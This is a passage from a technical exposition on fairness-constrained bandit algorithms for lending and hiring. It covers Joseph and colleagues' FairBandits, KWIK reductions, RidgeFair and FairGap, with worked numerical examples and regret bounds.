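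Proving this takes some care, because the definition of fairness holds the qualities fixed and bounds the probability of unfairness over random loan records. It doesn't specify how likely two groups are to be equal given a particular record. Joseph and colleagues connect the two with Bayes' rule. A δ-fair algorithm is unfair with probability at most δ for any fixed set of qualities, so the same bound holds on average when coin tosses choose the qualities. Now suppose someone sets the qualities by coin toss, generates the loan records, then discards the original qualities and draws new ones according to their probabilities given the records. The new qualities and the records have the same joint distribution as the original qualities and the records, so the probability of unfairness is still at most δ.

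If the algorithm treats two neighbors differently when the data still leave a probability above 2δ that they are equal, its risk of being unfair is above 2δ. Its average risk is at most δ, so this can happen at most half of the time. With probability at least one half, the algorithm therefore either keeps choosing uniformly at random from everyone or has collected enough data to be at least 1 − 2δ confident that the neighbors it treats differently are unequal.

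The probability that two neighbors are equal is the product of the probabilities that each is on the shared rung. For this product to fall below 2δ, at least one factor must fall below √(2δ). With δ = 0.001, the lender must be more than 95 percent sure which rung one of the groups is on. After n loans, a repayment rate typically differs from the true quality by about 1/√n, so to distinguish two rungs separated by a distance of order 1/k, the lender needs on the order of k² loans (k² ln(1/δ) in the exact statement). For a group near the middle of a ten-group ladder, this typically takes more than a thousand loans.

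During the lottery, each group gets only one loan in k, so collecting k² observations of any group takes about k³ rounds. In the ten-group case, the lender's borrowers repay about 53 percent of the time on average, compared with about 68 percent for the best group, so the lender loses about 0.15 repayments per loan throughout the lottery.

The argument applies even to a lender that knows how the ladder works and lacks only the results of the coin tosses. Without the fairness rule, this lender would need only a number of rounds proportional to k. A few loans per group would show that the bottom of the ladder is much worse than the top, and the top groups are so nearly equal that choosing among them hardly matters. The fair lender uses almost all of its data to compare neighboring groups, which makes hardly any difference to its profit.

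The example is so hard because the groups' qualities are 1/(3k) apart. If they were much closer together, a lottery would lose little reward because all groups would be about equally good, and if they were much further apart, k of them would not fit between 0 and 1. A chain of k groups can cover a wide range of qualities only if neighboring groups are about 1/k apart, and FairBandits needs about k³ rounds to make its intervals that narrow. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on k³.

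### From the worst case to ordinary ones

The lower bound shows that a lender can't promise both fairness and fast learning for every possible set of groups, though some sets may be easier. How quickly FairBandits learns depends mostly on whether there is a wide gap near the top of the ranking.

Suppose a lender has ten groups and δ = 0.05. If one group has a quality of 0.80 and the other nine have 0.50, the leader's interval separates from the rest after about 4,700 loans. The lender can never rank the other nine, which are exactly tied, but it doesn't need to. If the ten qualities instead run from 0.40 to 0.70 in equal steps, the lottery among all ten lasts for about 550,000 loans, so the lender may never get beyond it. This figure is the cube of the number of groups, 1,000, multiplied by about 550 for the constants and logarithms that the usual comparison leaves out.

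When there are many groups, their qualities can't all be far apart, because they lie between 0 and 1. If the qualities fall at random in that range, the widest gap between neighbors is typically about (ln k)/k for k groups, not much wider than if the groups were evenly spaced. FairBandits then draws lots among all the groups for nearly as long as in the worst case. For ten groups, the widest gap averages about 0.26, which takes some 6,600 loans to detect. That gap may lie near the bottom of the ranking, in which case only the weakest groups drop out.

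Simulations in the Rawlsian draft show the same pattern for a related algorithm that learns from the contents of applications. Joseph and colleagues drew the groups' weights at random, ran 1,000 rounds for each number of groups, and averaged over 1,000 trials. With few groups, the extra regret compared with a variant of UCB was low and almost flat, because the groups were usually far enough apart to distinguish. It then rose roughly in proportion to the number of groups, more slowly than the theoretical bound. Finally it leveled off, because so many groups were crowded together that the algorithm was already choosing almost at random, and adding more could hardly make it worse. When the weights could spread over a wider range, it took more groups to reach this stage.

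In one run with five groups and a million rounds, the chain often included every group at the start and usually only the top few at the end. It didn't shrink steadily, because new applicants arrived each round and some sets of applicants were harder to tell apart.

Zhang and Wang get a much smaller increase in regret by assuming that close calls are rare. In their linear model, the probability that two arms differ by less than some small amount is at most proportional to that amount, and each arm is the best by a clear margin for some share of the viewers. Regret must then grow with (log T)² under their rule, compared with log T without it. Over 10,000 rounds the extra factor is about 9, constants aside. They treat the number of arms as fixed, so their result doesn't contradict the k³ bound or show how the extra regret grows with more arms.

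They also simulated ten arms over 5,000 rounds. Their fair algorithm had regret on the same overall scale as the standard learning methods and made far fewer unfair decisions. Different arms had an advantage for different viewers, which helped the algorithm. A lender would not get this help if its ten groups always ranked in the same order with small gaps between them.

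## Which qualifications can be learned fairly

FairBandits learns one number for each group, but a lender that reads applications has to learn a quality function fⱼ for each group. Most applicants have never borrowed from the lender before, so it has to judge them from other people's loans. It also has to determine, for each new application, whether those loans provide enough evidence.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". Joseph and colleagues (2016) prove that how much performance a learner loses by learning fairly depends on how often a KWIK learner would have to give that answer.

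### Learning without guessing

A KWIK learner receives applications one at a time. For each, it either predicts the quality or answers "I don't know", and it sees the outcome only when it answers "I don't know". The designer specifies a class C of possible quality functions and assumes that the true function is in C. The learner has KWIK bound m(ε, δ) if, for every function in C and every sequence of applications, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of its predictions are within ε of the true quality and it answers "I don't know" at most m(ε, δ) times.

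Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One of the regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight, without knowing who the two are. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit every evening so far. If they all give the same prediction for tonight, it makes that prediction. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", and the evening's outcome eliminates at least one pair. It can therefore give this answer at most 89 times, although there are 1,024 possible guest lists.

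Loans are harder because a single repayment or default reveals little about the probability of repayment. For one class of applicants with a fixed repayment rate, a learner needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) outcomes, which is 738 if ε and δ are both 0.05. Learning 100 separate classes takes nearly 166,000. If an application contains 20 yes-or-no items and every combination is its own class, there are over a million classes, and the bound is about 3.7 billion outcomes. To learn from detailed applications, the lender therefore has to assume some connection between the classes.

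A weighted sum is one such connection. In another example from Li and colleagues, a program looks for the cheapest route through a network, where the cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known numbers. The program doesn't know the weights, but it has seen that a stretch with the numbers (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A stretch with (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2, whatever the weights are, but the cost of one with (0, 0, 1) is still unknown. A program that guessed that all the weights were 1 would fit the data, but it would estimate the cost of the best route at 14 instead of the true 12 and so keep taking a route that costs 13. A lender that gives up on a group after a few defaults can get stuck in the same way. The KWIK learner instead treats the missing cost as unknown until it observes it. Without noise, it needs at most d such observations, where d is the number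 of weights.

Like the fairness rule, the KWIK bound must hold for any order of applications, even one chosen to make learning difficult.

### From a KWIK learner to a fair lender

In KWIKToFair, Joseph and colleagues' first construction, the lender runs a separate KWIK learner for each group and consults all of them every day. If any learner outputs "I don't know", the lender draws lots among all k applicants. Otherwise, the lender gives each prediction an interval extending ε on either side and draws lots among the applicants whose intervals are chained to the highest one.

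Suppose ε is 0.04 and the predictions for three applicants are 0.80, 0.74 and 0.55. The intervals of the top two overlap, so each has an even chance of the loan, and the third has none. If the learner for the third applicant had answered "I don't know", the lender couldn't rule out that this applicant was as good as the others, so all three would have a one-third chance. The lender repeats this procedure from scratch every day. Unlike FairBandits, it doesn't permanently exclude a group, because the group's next applicant may be much better.

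This algorithm is fair for the same reason as FairBandits, as long as all predictions are within ε of the truth. On days when any prediction is "I don't know", everyone has the same chance of being chosen.

The regret depends on how often each kind of day occurs. When every learner makes a prediction, the chain contains at most k intervals, each 2ε wide, so the lender loses at most 2kε. When some learner answers "I don't know", the lender may lose as much as 1. A learner gets to see the outcome only if its own applicant wins the lottery, which happens about once in k times. If someone else wins, the algorithm resets the learner to its earlier state, as if the application had never arrived. Each learner can therefore cause a lottery on about k × m days, and all k learners together on about k²m days. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the total regret over T days is at most

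kεT + k²m(ε, δ′),

where δ′ is a much smaller failure probability than δ, because the learners must be right on every day and for every group. More accurate predictions reduce the first term, but they require more data and so increase the second. The algorithm chooses ε to balance the two.

### From a fair lender to a KWIK learner

The reverse construction, FairToKWIK, turns any fair algorithm with low regret into a KWIK learner. To estimate a real applicant's unknown quality, it compares the applicant with artificial ones whose quality the designer can set to 0, ε/2, ε and so on up to 1. For each setting, FairToKWIK computes the probability that the fair algorithm would choose each applicant, without making the choice.

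Suppose the settings are 0.1 apart, so that ε is 0.2, and the real applicant's quality is 0.63. A fair algorithm can favor the real applicant only when the artificial applicant's quality is below 0.63, and the artificial applicant only when it is above 0.63. Suppose the algorithm favors the real applicant at every setting up to 0.5, gives equal chances at 0.6, and favors the artificial applicant from 0.7 upwards. The real applicant's quality must then lie between 0.5 and 0.7. FairToKWIK predicts 0.5, the highest setting at which the algorithm favors the real applicant, so its error is less than 0.2.

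If the fair algorithm gives equal chances at two or more settings, FairToKWIK answers "I don't know". It then picks one of two such settings at random and lets the fair algorithm make a real choice and learn from the result. If the fair algorithm chooses the artificial applicant, FairToKWIK simulates the result.

Each "I don't know" costs the fair algorithm something. The two settings are at least ε/2 apart, so the real applicant's quality differs from the chosen setting by at least ε/4 on average. Drawing lots between two people loses half the difference between them, which here is at least ε/8. If there are m such answers, the algorithm's regret over those m rounds is therefore at least mε/8. If its regret is known to be at most c√m for some constant c, then m can't exceed 64c²/ε². With ε = 0.1, that is 6,400c². (The exact bound also grows slowly with T, because the fair algorithm has to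 be run with a very small failure probability.)

A fair algorithm with low regret must eventually know every applicant's quality, because it has to draw lots between two people until it is confident which is better. An ordinary algorithm only has to choose good applicants most of the time, and a correct guess serves it as well as knowledge would. An applicant may face a competitor of any quality, so a fair algorithm can choose well in every case only if it knows each applicant's quality to within a small margin.

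FairBandits never learns the exact quality of the groups it drops, but in its setting each group faces the same competitors every day. When applicants differ from day to day, someone with a 40 percent chance of repaying may be the weakest candidate one day and the strongest the next.

### Weighted sums

Together, the two constructions allow results about KWIK learning to be applied to fair lending. Joseph and colleagues first do this for the case where quality is a weighted sum of d items in the application, with separate unknown weights for each group. Strehl and Littman had already found a KWIK learner for weighted sums with noisy outcomes. It estimates the weights by least squares and predicts only if past cases resemble the new one closely enough to support the estimate. Its KWIK bound is of order d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

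With this bound, the two parts of the regret balance when ε = (kd³/T)^(1/5). The total regret is then of order

T^(4/5) × k^(6/5) × d^(3/5),

again up to logarithms, or k³ ln(k/δ) if that is larger. The average loss per loan falls towards zero, and the cost grows only polynomially with the number of groups and items.

This approach can still require a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average loss guarantees nothing until it drops below 1, which takes k⁶d³ loans for k groups and d items. With 20 items, that is 512,000 loans for two groups and 8 billion for ten. Much of this requirement comes from using a general-purpose KWIK learner, and later algorithms designed specifically for weighted sums need far less data.

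### Lists of requirements

Some qualifications are conjunctions, rules that require an applicant to meet every condition on a list. For instance, an applicant may be a good risk only if she has a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. Suppose an application has d yes-or-no attributes and the lender doesn't know which of them each group's rule requires. Applicants who meet all their group's requirements have a quality of 1, and everyone else has a quality of 0. There is no noise, so one loan shows whether that applicant was qualified.

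Without the fairness rule, this is easy. The algorithm ConjunctionBandit starts by assuming that every attribute is required in every group. It chooses at random among the applicants who meet their group's current list, or among all applicants if nobody does. Whenever someone who doesn't meet the list turns out to be qualified, the algorithm removes from the group's list every attribute that person lacked. The list always contains all the true requirements, so anyone who meets it is qualified. Each correction removes at least one attribute, so each group needs at most d corrections. The regret is at most k²d, which is 80 for two groups and 20 attributes, however long the algorithm runs.

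ConjunctionBandit is unfair because its lists of requirements for each group shrink at different rates. If group A's list is already correct and group B's still contains an unnecessary degree requirement, a qualified applicant from B without a degree is certain to lose to an equally qualified one from A.

A fair lender can't act on a list of required attributes that may include unnecessary ones, and this can delay it for a very long time. Suppose there are two groups and 20 attributes, and group B's applicants are always qualified. Group A's applicants are qualified only if they have all 20 attributes, but the lender doesn't know this. Group A's applicants arrive in order of how many attributes they have, starting with none, and each combination comes up once. Only the last of them, who has all 20, is qualified.

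When A's applicant has a particular set of seven attributes, every earlier applicant from A had fewer attributes or a different set of seven, so each lacked at least one of these seven. The lender would have seen the same failures if the rule required these seven attributes and nothing else. In that case, today's applicant is qualified and must have the same chance as B's, so the lender has to draw lots. The same reasoning applies every day for 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 days. Throughout, group A always fails and group B would always succeed, so the lender loses half a repayment a day on average.

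Joseph and colleagues prove their result differently, by combining FairToKWIK with a known lower bound for KWIK learners. They show that for every T up to 2^(d−1), if δ is below 1/(2T), any fair algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least T/4. With 20 attributes, the worst-case regret is at least 131,072 after 524,288 rounds, compared with at most 80 for ConjunctionBandit.

For 20 items, the delay for conjunctions is about as long as the one in the bound for weighted sums, but it grows much faster. With 40 items and two groups, k⁶d³ is about 4 million loans, while 2^(d−1) is about 550 billion. The figure for weighted sums is also only an upper limit, which better algorithms can lower, whereas no algorithm can lower the figure for conjunctions because the lender lacks information that more computing power wouldn't supply.

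The result depends on an unfavorable order of applicants. Suppose instead that the rule requires three of the 20 attributes, and each applicant has each attribute with probability one half, independently of the others. One applicant in eight is then qualified, and each success eliminates about half of the remaining unnecessary attributes. A lender choosing between two groups by lottery would typically know both rules exactly after roughly a hundred loans. Real attributes are correlated, so some combinations are rare and the lender would take longer to be certain about them.

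Prior knowledge also helps. If the lender knows that no rule requires more than three attributes, there are only 1,351 possible rules for each group. The method from the bar example then returns "I don't know" at most 1,350 times for each group. With two groups, KWIKToFair would draw lots for this reason on at most about 5,400 days, whatever the order of applicants. But if a group's rule requires four attributes, the lender may become certain of something false, and the fairness guarantee no longer holds.

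### Models too complex to certify

Li and colleagues left open how KWIK learning should work when the true function isn't in the assumed class. This is normal in practice, since no one expects repayment to follow a weighted sum exactly. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) describes a later version, in which some function in the class comes within Δ of the truth and predictions may be off by slightly more than 2Δ. If Δ is five percentage points, the lender has to allow for errors of about ten points in either direction. It could then favor one applicant over another only if their predicted chances of repaying were more than about 20 points apart, no matter how much data it had. The 2021 paper proposes that a learner keep abstaining on cases that no function in the class fits well. In KWIKToFair, this would mean a lottery among all applicants whenever one of them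 was such a case.

One can also let the learner make a few mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies the range between KWIK learning, which allows no mistakes, and the older mistake-bound model, which allows no "I don't know" answers. The two models differ greatly for conjunctions. Li and colleagues state that a learner that always answers "unqualified" when in doubt makes at most d + 1 mistakes. *Learning Disjunctions* examines rules that require at least one of several attributes, which are conjunctions with yes and no swapped. If there are n attributes and the number of mistakes allowed is a small fixed fraction of n, such as n/100, the number of "I don't know" answers grows only in proportion to n. If the number of mistakes has to grow more slowly than n/log n, the number of "I don't know" answers grows faster than any polynomial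 in n.

For a lender, however, each of these mistakes may be an unfair decision about a particular person. Accepting them would mean limiting unfair decisions instead of banning them, an approach that Joseph and colleagues reject.

Assumptions about how applicants arrive can make even flexible models learnable. Zhang and Wang allow any sufficiently smooth quality function, so that similar contexts have similar qualities. They assume that contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, that close calls are rare, and that some technical conditions hold. Fairness then increases regret by at most a power of log T. Learning is still slow when there are many features, with or without the fairness rule. In one typical case, regret over T rounds with d features grows as T^(d/(d+4)). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 100 for two features and 100,000 for 20.

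Large neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Researchers are teaching language models to admit ignorance, but they usually measure success by averages. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trains models to add "I don't know" to answers on subjects they know nothing about, and evaluates them by benchmark scores. *KnowRL* (2025) has a model judge eight times whether it can do a task and rewards it for consistent judgments without checking them against outside labels, so the model can be rewarded for judgments that are consistent but wrong. A lender that relied on such judgments would have no bound on the probability of treating someone unfairly.

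Conformal abstention mathematically guarantees a limit on the share of wrong answers among the questions the model chooses to answer. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) extends it to learning from partial feedback, which is the kind a lender gets. But the permitted errors could all concern one small group, whereas KWIK learning limits the probability of making any error at all.

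Another approach is to let the learner ask a mentor. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) does this in unfamiliar situations, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero. This assumes that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. A lender usually has no mentor who knows whether an unfamiliar applicant will repay. It can find out only by making the loan, and until it knows, the meritocratic rule requires it to give the other applicants the same chance.

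## Fair selection from large pools without group labels

FairBandits and KWIKToFair learn about each of k groups separately, and each day they choose one person from a pool with exactly one applicant per group. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, calls this setup unrealistic. Joseph and colleagues agree, because it forces people and groups to compete for a single place. An employer may get forty applications from one group and none from another, and may be willing to hire everyone who is good enough.

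The 2017 model drops these limits and scores everybody with the same unknown weights β for the d items in an application x. Up to k people apply in each round, and the decision maker selects exactly one of them, exactly m, or as many as it likes. Rewards run from −1 to 1. A negative quality means the lender can expect to lose money on the loan, so a lender without a budget limit would ideally accept everyone with quality above zero.

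### Why nobody has to record groups

The group-free definition protects any groups defined later because it covers every pair of applicants. Six applicants, for example, form 15 pairs. If someone later divides them into two groups of three, nine of those pairs have one member in each group. Fairness between the groups concerns only those nine, so an algorithm that treats all 15 pairs fairly is also fair between the groups. The same holds for any of the 31 ways to split six people into two groups, and for finer divisions, such as by age, sex and region together.

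If the application leaves out group membership, the lender can't weigh a college degree differently for different groups. Two people with identical applications then count as equally qualified, whatever their groups. If no single set of weights fits the pooled applicants, the assumption behind the guarantee fails.

In return, each loan provides information about all applicants. A loan to one graduate helps the lender estimate the value of a degree for all later graduates, whereas the earlier algorithms would have used the result only to learn about that borrower's group.

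### How RidgeFair works

Joseph and colleagues call their algorithm RidgeFair, after ridge regression, the method it uses to estimate the weights. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimize the squared errors on past loans. Ridge regression adds a penalty, γ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the estimates towards zero and keeps them stable when there are few data. With a matrix V equal to γ times the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all past borrowers, the estimate is

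β̂ = V⁻¹ × (the sum of each past borrower's reward times that borrower's x).

In round t, the algorithm gives each new applicant x an interval centered on the estimated score ⟨β̂, x⟩. It extends to either side by

√(xᵀV⁻¹x) × ( √(2d ln((1 + t/γ)/δ)) + √γ ).

The second factor is the same for all of that day's applicants. The first depends on how much the past borrowers reveal about each applicant. Suppose applications have two items, γ is 1, and the lender has made 100 loans to people with the list (1, 0) and four to people with (0, 1). Then xᵀV⁻¹x is 1/101 for a new applicant with (1, 0) and 1/5 for one with (0, 1), so the second applicant's interval is about 4.5 times as wide.

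These intervals are cautious. With δ = 0.05, even the narrower one extends 0.65 to either side, on a scale where rewards range from −1 to 1. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 6,200 loans to people of the first kind. The intervals have to be wide enough to allow for many kinds of noise and for the lender's earlier decisions having determined what data it has. In their simulations, Joseph and colleagues used a simpler algorithm with intervals designed for normally distributed noise, because those are narrower.

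RidgeFair then links applicants with overlapping intervals into chains, as FairBandits does. It works down from the highest chain, accepting everyone in each chain as long as there are enough places. If a chain has more members than there are places left, RidgeFair fills those places by lottery among the members.

### Six applicants and three places

Suppose that six people apply for three loans and the lender has computed these intervals.

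| Applicant | Interval for quality | Chain | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 to 0.78 | top | 1 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.52 | middle | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.44 | middle | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.22 to 0.34 | middle | 2/3 |
| 5 | −0.04 to 0.14 | bottom | 0 |
| 6 | −0.12 to −0.02 | bottom | 0 |

Applicant 1 is alone in the top chain and gets a loan. That leaves two loans for the three people in the middle chain, so each has a two-thirds chance. Applicants 2 and 4 must have the same chance, although their intervals don't overlap, because applicant 3's interval overlaps both. If the true qualities lie at the centers of the intervals, the best three applicants have a total quality of 1.53, while the three chosen this way have a total of 1.44 on average.

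If the lender had four loans to give, it would accept applicants 1 to 4 without a lottery. Slightly widening one applicant's interval can also change another's chances a lot. If applicant 2's interval reached up to 0.63, it would overlap with applicant 1's, and the top chain would have four applicants for three loans. Applicant 1's chance of getting a loan would fall from 100% to 75%.

Without a limit on the number of loans, RidgeFair accepts everyone whose interval reaches above zero and everyone chained to such a person. Here it would accept all six. Applicant 6 is almost certainly a bad risk, but applicant 5 may be a good one and may also be no better than applicant 6, so the lender can't accept applicant 5 without applicant 6. This version never needs a lottery. As long as the intervals are correct, every applicant with positive quality has an interval that reaches above zero and is accepted,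 so the only possible mistake is accepting too many people.

### What the fairness costs

As with FairBandits, the loss in a round can be as large as the combined width of all the intervals in the chain. But when there is one place and at most k people in the chain, each of them has at least a 1/k chance of getting it, so the combined width is at most k times the expected width of the interval that the lottery picks.

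Joseph and colleagues use this relation to bound the regret. Over T rounds, the widths of the chosen applicants' intervals add up to about d√T, because each loan narrows the intervals of similar people. Multiplying by k gives a regret of order dk√T for one selection per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound is dkm√T for m selections and dk²√T for unlimited selections, so the regret bound per available place is about the same in all three cases.

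To compare this bound with the one for KWIKToFair, we have to give each group its own weights again. RidgeFair can do this with a list k times as long, which turns dk√T into dk²√T. A variant in the April 2017 version of the Rawlsian draft runs a separate regression for each group and does slightly better. The last two columns of the table give the number of rounds after which each bound on the average loss drops below 1, the point where it begins to guarantee something. These numbers are for 20 items per application and leave out constants and logarithms.

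| Algorithm | Regret bound | With 2 applicants a round | With 10 applicants a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIKToFair, separate weights for each group | T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5) | 512,000 | 8 billion |
| RidgeFair, separate weights in one long list | dk²√T | 6,400 | 4 million |
| RidgeFair, separate regressions | d√(k³T) | 3,200 | 400,000 |
| RidgeFair, the same weights for everyone | dk√T | 1,600 | 40,000 |

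The new bounds also improve faster. After 10 million rounds with two groups, the bound on the average loss is about 0.55 for KWIKToFair and 0.025 for RidgeFair with one long list. The bound for separate regressions matches the lower bounds for fair algorithms in how it grows with k and T, so only its dependence on d could improve, by at most a factor of √d. According to the April 2017 draft, this bound is k√d times the best bound without the fairness rule, or about 45 times for ten groups and 20 items.

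All of these bounds assume that the rule covers every pair of applicants the algorithm compares. A lender that had to be fair only between certain groups could use the same algorithm, and its regret would be no larger.

### How many people UCB passes over

The fair algorithms would have little benefit if ordinary ones rarely treated anyone unfairly in practice. In the paper's supplement, Joseph and colleagues count the people a version of UCB "mistreats", meaning that it rejects them but accepts someone with lower expected quality in the same round. The simulated applicants have two features, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. Ten people apply in each of 10,000 rounds, and the algorithm accepts everyone whose interval reaches above zero. The noise in the rewards is about twice the typical spread in the applicants' qualities.

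Over 100 runs, each with new weights, UCB mistreated an average of nearly 400 of the 100,000 applicants per run, or about 0.4 percent. The fair version's results were consistent with its guarantee.

Most of the mistreated people in this experiment were not good applicants. If the intervals are correct, UCB accepts everyone with positive quality, so it can mistreat only people whose quality is zero or below. Suppose one applicant has a quality of −0.05 and an interval from −0.09 to −0.01, and another has a quality of −0.40 and an interval from −0.90 to 0.10. UCB rejects the first and accepts the second. This is unfair to the first applicant, who is the better of the two, but a lender that knew their true qualities would have rejected both.

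A second experiment measured which applicants were mistreated. Quality depended only on the first of two features, but the algorithm was not given this information. Between 80 and 95 percent of applicants belonged to a majority whose two features were always equal, while the minority's features were independent of each other. Across 1,000 runs of 25 rounds each, UCB was on average much more likely to mistreat members of the majority.

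When both features equal x, the reward depends on (β₁ + β₂)x, so the lender learns only the sum of the two weights from loans to the majority. That sum is enough to judge other members of the majority, and their confidence intervals soon become narrow. The lender needs each weight separately to judge members of the minority, so their intervals stay wide and UCB gives these applicants the bonus for uncertainty.

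The April 2017 draft contains a related experiment in which places are scarce, so good applicants can lose. In each round the algorithm chooses between one person from each of two groups. Group 1 has a majority of 90 percent and a minority of 10 percent, built as in the experiment above, and quality has the same distribution in both. Joseph and colleagues ran a million simulations of 25 rounds each. When the algorithm made a wrong choice, members of the majority were nearly seven times as likely as members of the minority to lose out. Group 1 suffered 59.6 percent of the wrong choices and group 2 the other 40.4 percent.

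A fair algorithm showed no such pattern on the same data. The definition of fairness doesn't guarantee this, and Joseph and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain it. They built the example to produce a strong effect, and 25 rounds cover only the start of learning, so the factor of seven doesn't estimate the effect at a real lender. The simulations show that unfairness from exploration can fall heavily on one part of a population even when nothing in the algorithm refers to it. Here it fell on the majority. Joseph and colleagues point out that the group with a history of discrimination can be the majority in the data, for example in criminal sentencing.

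### Pools too large to count

RidgeFair's bounds grow with the number of applicants per round, so they become useless for very large pools. In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues study the extreme case of an infinite pool that fills a continuous region. With two features, the region might be a square containing an applicant for every combination of values between −1 and 1. Each person's chance of selection is then usually zero, so the rule compares probability densities instead. A lender may also mix fair policies, for instance by tossing a coin each day to choose between selecting the best applicant and drawing one at random from the whole pool.

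Their algorithm, FairGap, assumes that the region is convex, which means that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. The highest weighted sum then always occurs at an extreme point, one that doesn't lie between two others. The extreme points of a square are its four corners. The lender therefore only needs to find the best extreme point. The difficulty depends on the gap, the difference in quality between the best extreme point and the second best. If the gap varies from round to round, the smallest gap determines the difficulty.

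FairGap first draws applicants at random from the whole region until it has enough data for a reliable estimate of the weights. In each later round, it computes intervals for the two extreme points with the highest estimated quality. If the intervals don't overlap, it picks the better one with certainty. Otherwise, it again draws at random from the whole region.

A lottery between the two leading corners would be unfair. Infinitely many applicants close to the better corner are better than the person at the other corner, yet they would have no chance of being picked, while that person would have an even chance. For a similar reason, the lender can't fairly pick the best two or three people from such a pool. Once it has taken the best, there is no second best, because between any other applicant and the best corner there is always someone better than that applicant.

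In the square, suppose the weights are 1 and 0.1. The four corners then have qualities of 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, so the gap between the best two is 0.2. A random applicant has an average quality of zero, so each random draw loses an average of 1.1 compared with picking the best corner. The lender may quickly learn that the first feature is good, but it has to keep drawing at random until it also knows whether the second is good or bad. A lender free of the fairness rule could guess, and would lose only 0.2 if it guessed wrong.

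FairGap's regret is at most of order log T divided by the square of the gap, times a constant that depends on the noise, the size of the region and how much random draws reveal about the weights. A gap ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times larger. The number of applicants doesn't appear in the bound, so it can also be useful for large finite pools. But if a new pool arrives every day, the two best candidates will almost tie on some days, so the smallest gap may be tiny.

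### A small doubt that ties everyone together

Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can avoid the dependence on the gap. For pools like the square and any gap, there are problems on which every fair algorithm has, with high probability, a regret of at least about 1 divided by the gap.

In the proof, the lender knows that the first weight is 1 and that the second is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε. Take ε = 0.1 and compare an applicant with features (0.50, 0) and one with (0.48, 1). The second is better if the second weight is above 0.02, which has a 40 percent probability. A fair algorithm may favor someone only if it is about 75 percent sure that they are better, so these two must have the same chance of selection. The applicant at (0.48, 1) must also have the same chance as the one at (0.48, 0), since they differ only in the second feature and either may be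 better. Repeating this with (0.46, 1) and so on crosses the whole square in 100 steps. The lender must therefore give people whose first feature is 1 the same chance as people whose first feature is −1, although it knows that the former are much better.

The lender draws at random until it learns something about the second weight. The noise in the proof is uniform between −1 and 1, and each loan has at most a 2ε chance of narrowing the range of possible weights. With ε = 0.001, the lender typically draws at random for 500 rounds or more and loses about 1 each time. For any number of rounds, there is an ε so small that the lender will probably still be drawing at random at the end. Without the fairness rule, some algorithms have regret that grows only as about √T, whatever the gap.

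FairGap's upper bound grows with 1/gap², while the lower bound grows only with 1/gap. The choice of noise may explain the difference. Uniform noise has sharp edges, and one reward near an edge can reveal a lot. With bell-shaped noise, finding the sign of a weight of size ε takes about 1/ε² observations, which would fit the upper bound better.

The problem disappears with only one feature, because a weight that is hard to learn also has little effect. If the weight is 0.01, the lender needs roughly 10,000 observations to learn its sign, but choosing at random in the meantime loses only about 0.01 per round, or 100 in total. With two features, uncertainty about the minor one forces the lender to choose by a lottery that ignores both, which also loses the benefit of the major one.

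### The circle

For some pools the gap is zero, and then fair learning is impossible. Joseph and colleagues consider a pool of all the points on a circle of radius 1, with weights that are also a point on the circle. The applicant at that point is the best, with a quality of 1, and the applicant on the opposite side is the worst, with a quality of −1. Every point on a circle is an extreme point, and some are arbitrarily close in quality to the best one, so the gap is zero.

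Suppose the lender knows the best applicant's position to within an arc of four degrees. It could pick the person in the middle of the arc and lose at most 0.0006. But two applicants are equally good if the best position is halfway between them, so the lender can't rank two people whose midpoint is near the middle of the arc. A chain of such pairs can alternate between the two sides of the arc, move two degrees further out at each step, and reach the far side of the circle after about 90 steps. The worst applicant must therefore have the same chance of being picked as the best.

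More data narrows the arc and shortens the steps, but the sequence still goes all the way around the circle. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, a fair algorithm must draw at random from the whole circle in every round. It then loses an average of 1 per round, which is no better than a lender that has learned nothing.

Real pools are finite, so the sequence eventually breaks. With k applicants spaced evenly around the circle, the lender can stop drawing lots once it knows the best position to within roughly 1/k of the circle. With normally distributed noise, this takes on the order of k² loans, or about a million for a pool of 1,000.

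## Qualification as long-term benefit to the institution

In the models so far, a lender's choices determine what it learns but don't affect who applies later. Hiring is different, because a firm that recruits from the same few places every year shapes its future workforce, reputation and applicant pool. Jabbari and colleagues extend meritocratic fairness to such decisions by redefining quality as an action's long-term value to the decision maker. They find that learning under this rule can be far slower than in any bandit problem with finitely many arms.

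### Why this year's reward is a poor measure

Suppose a firm can recruit either from its usual pool or from a broader pool of people whose backgrounds differ from those of its employees. The usual pool brings a reward of 0.6 this year and changes nothing else. The broader pool brings only 0.4 this year, because the firm has to learn how to assess and train these recruits, but 0.8 in every later year, because better applicants start to apply. If quality meant immediate reward, the firm could never favor the broader pool, even once it knew that doing so would bring more reward over time. Jabbari and colleagues reject that definition because it would prohibit any short-term sacrifice. They also argue that a decision's long-term impact matters to whether it is fair.

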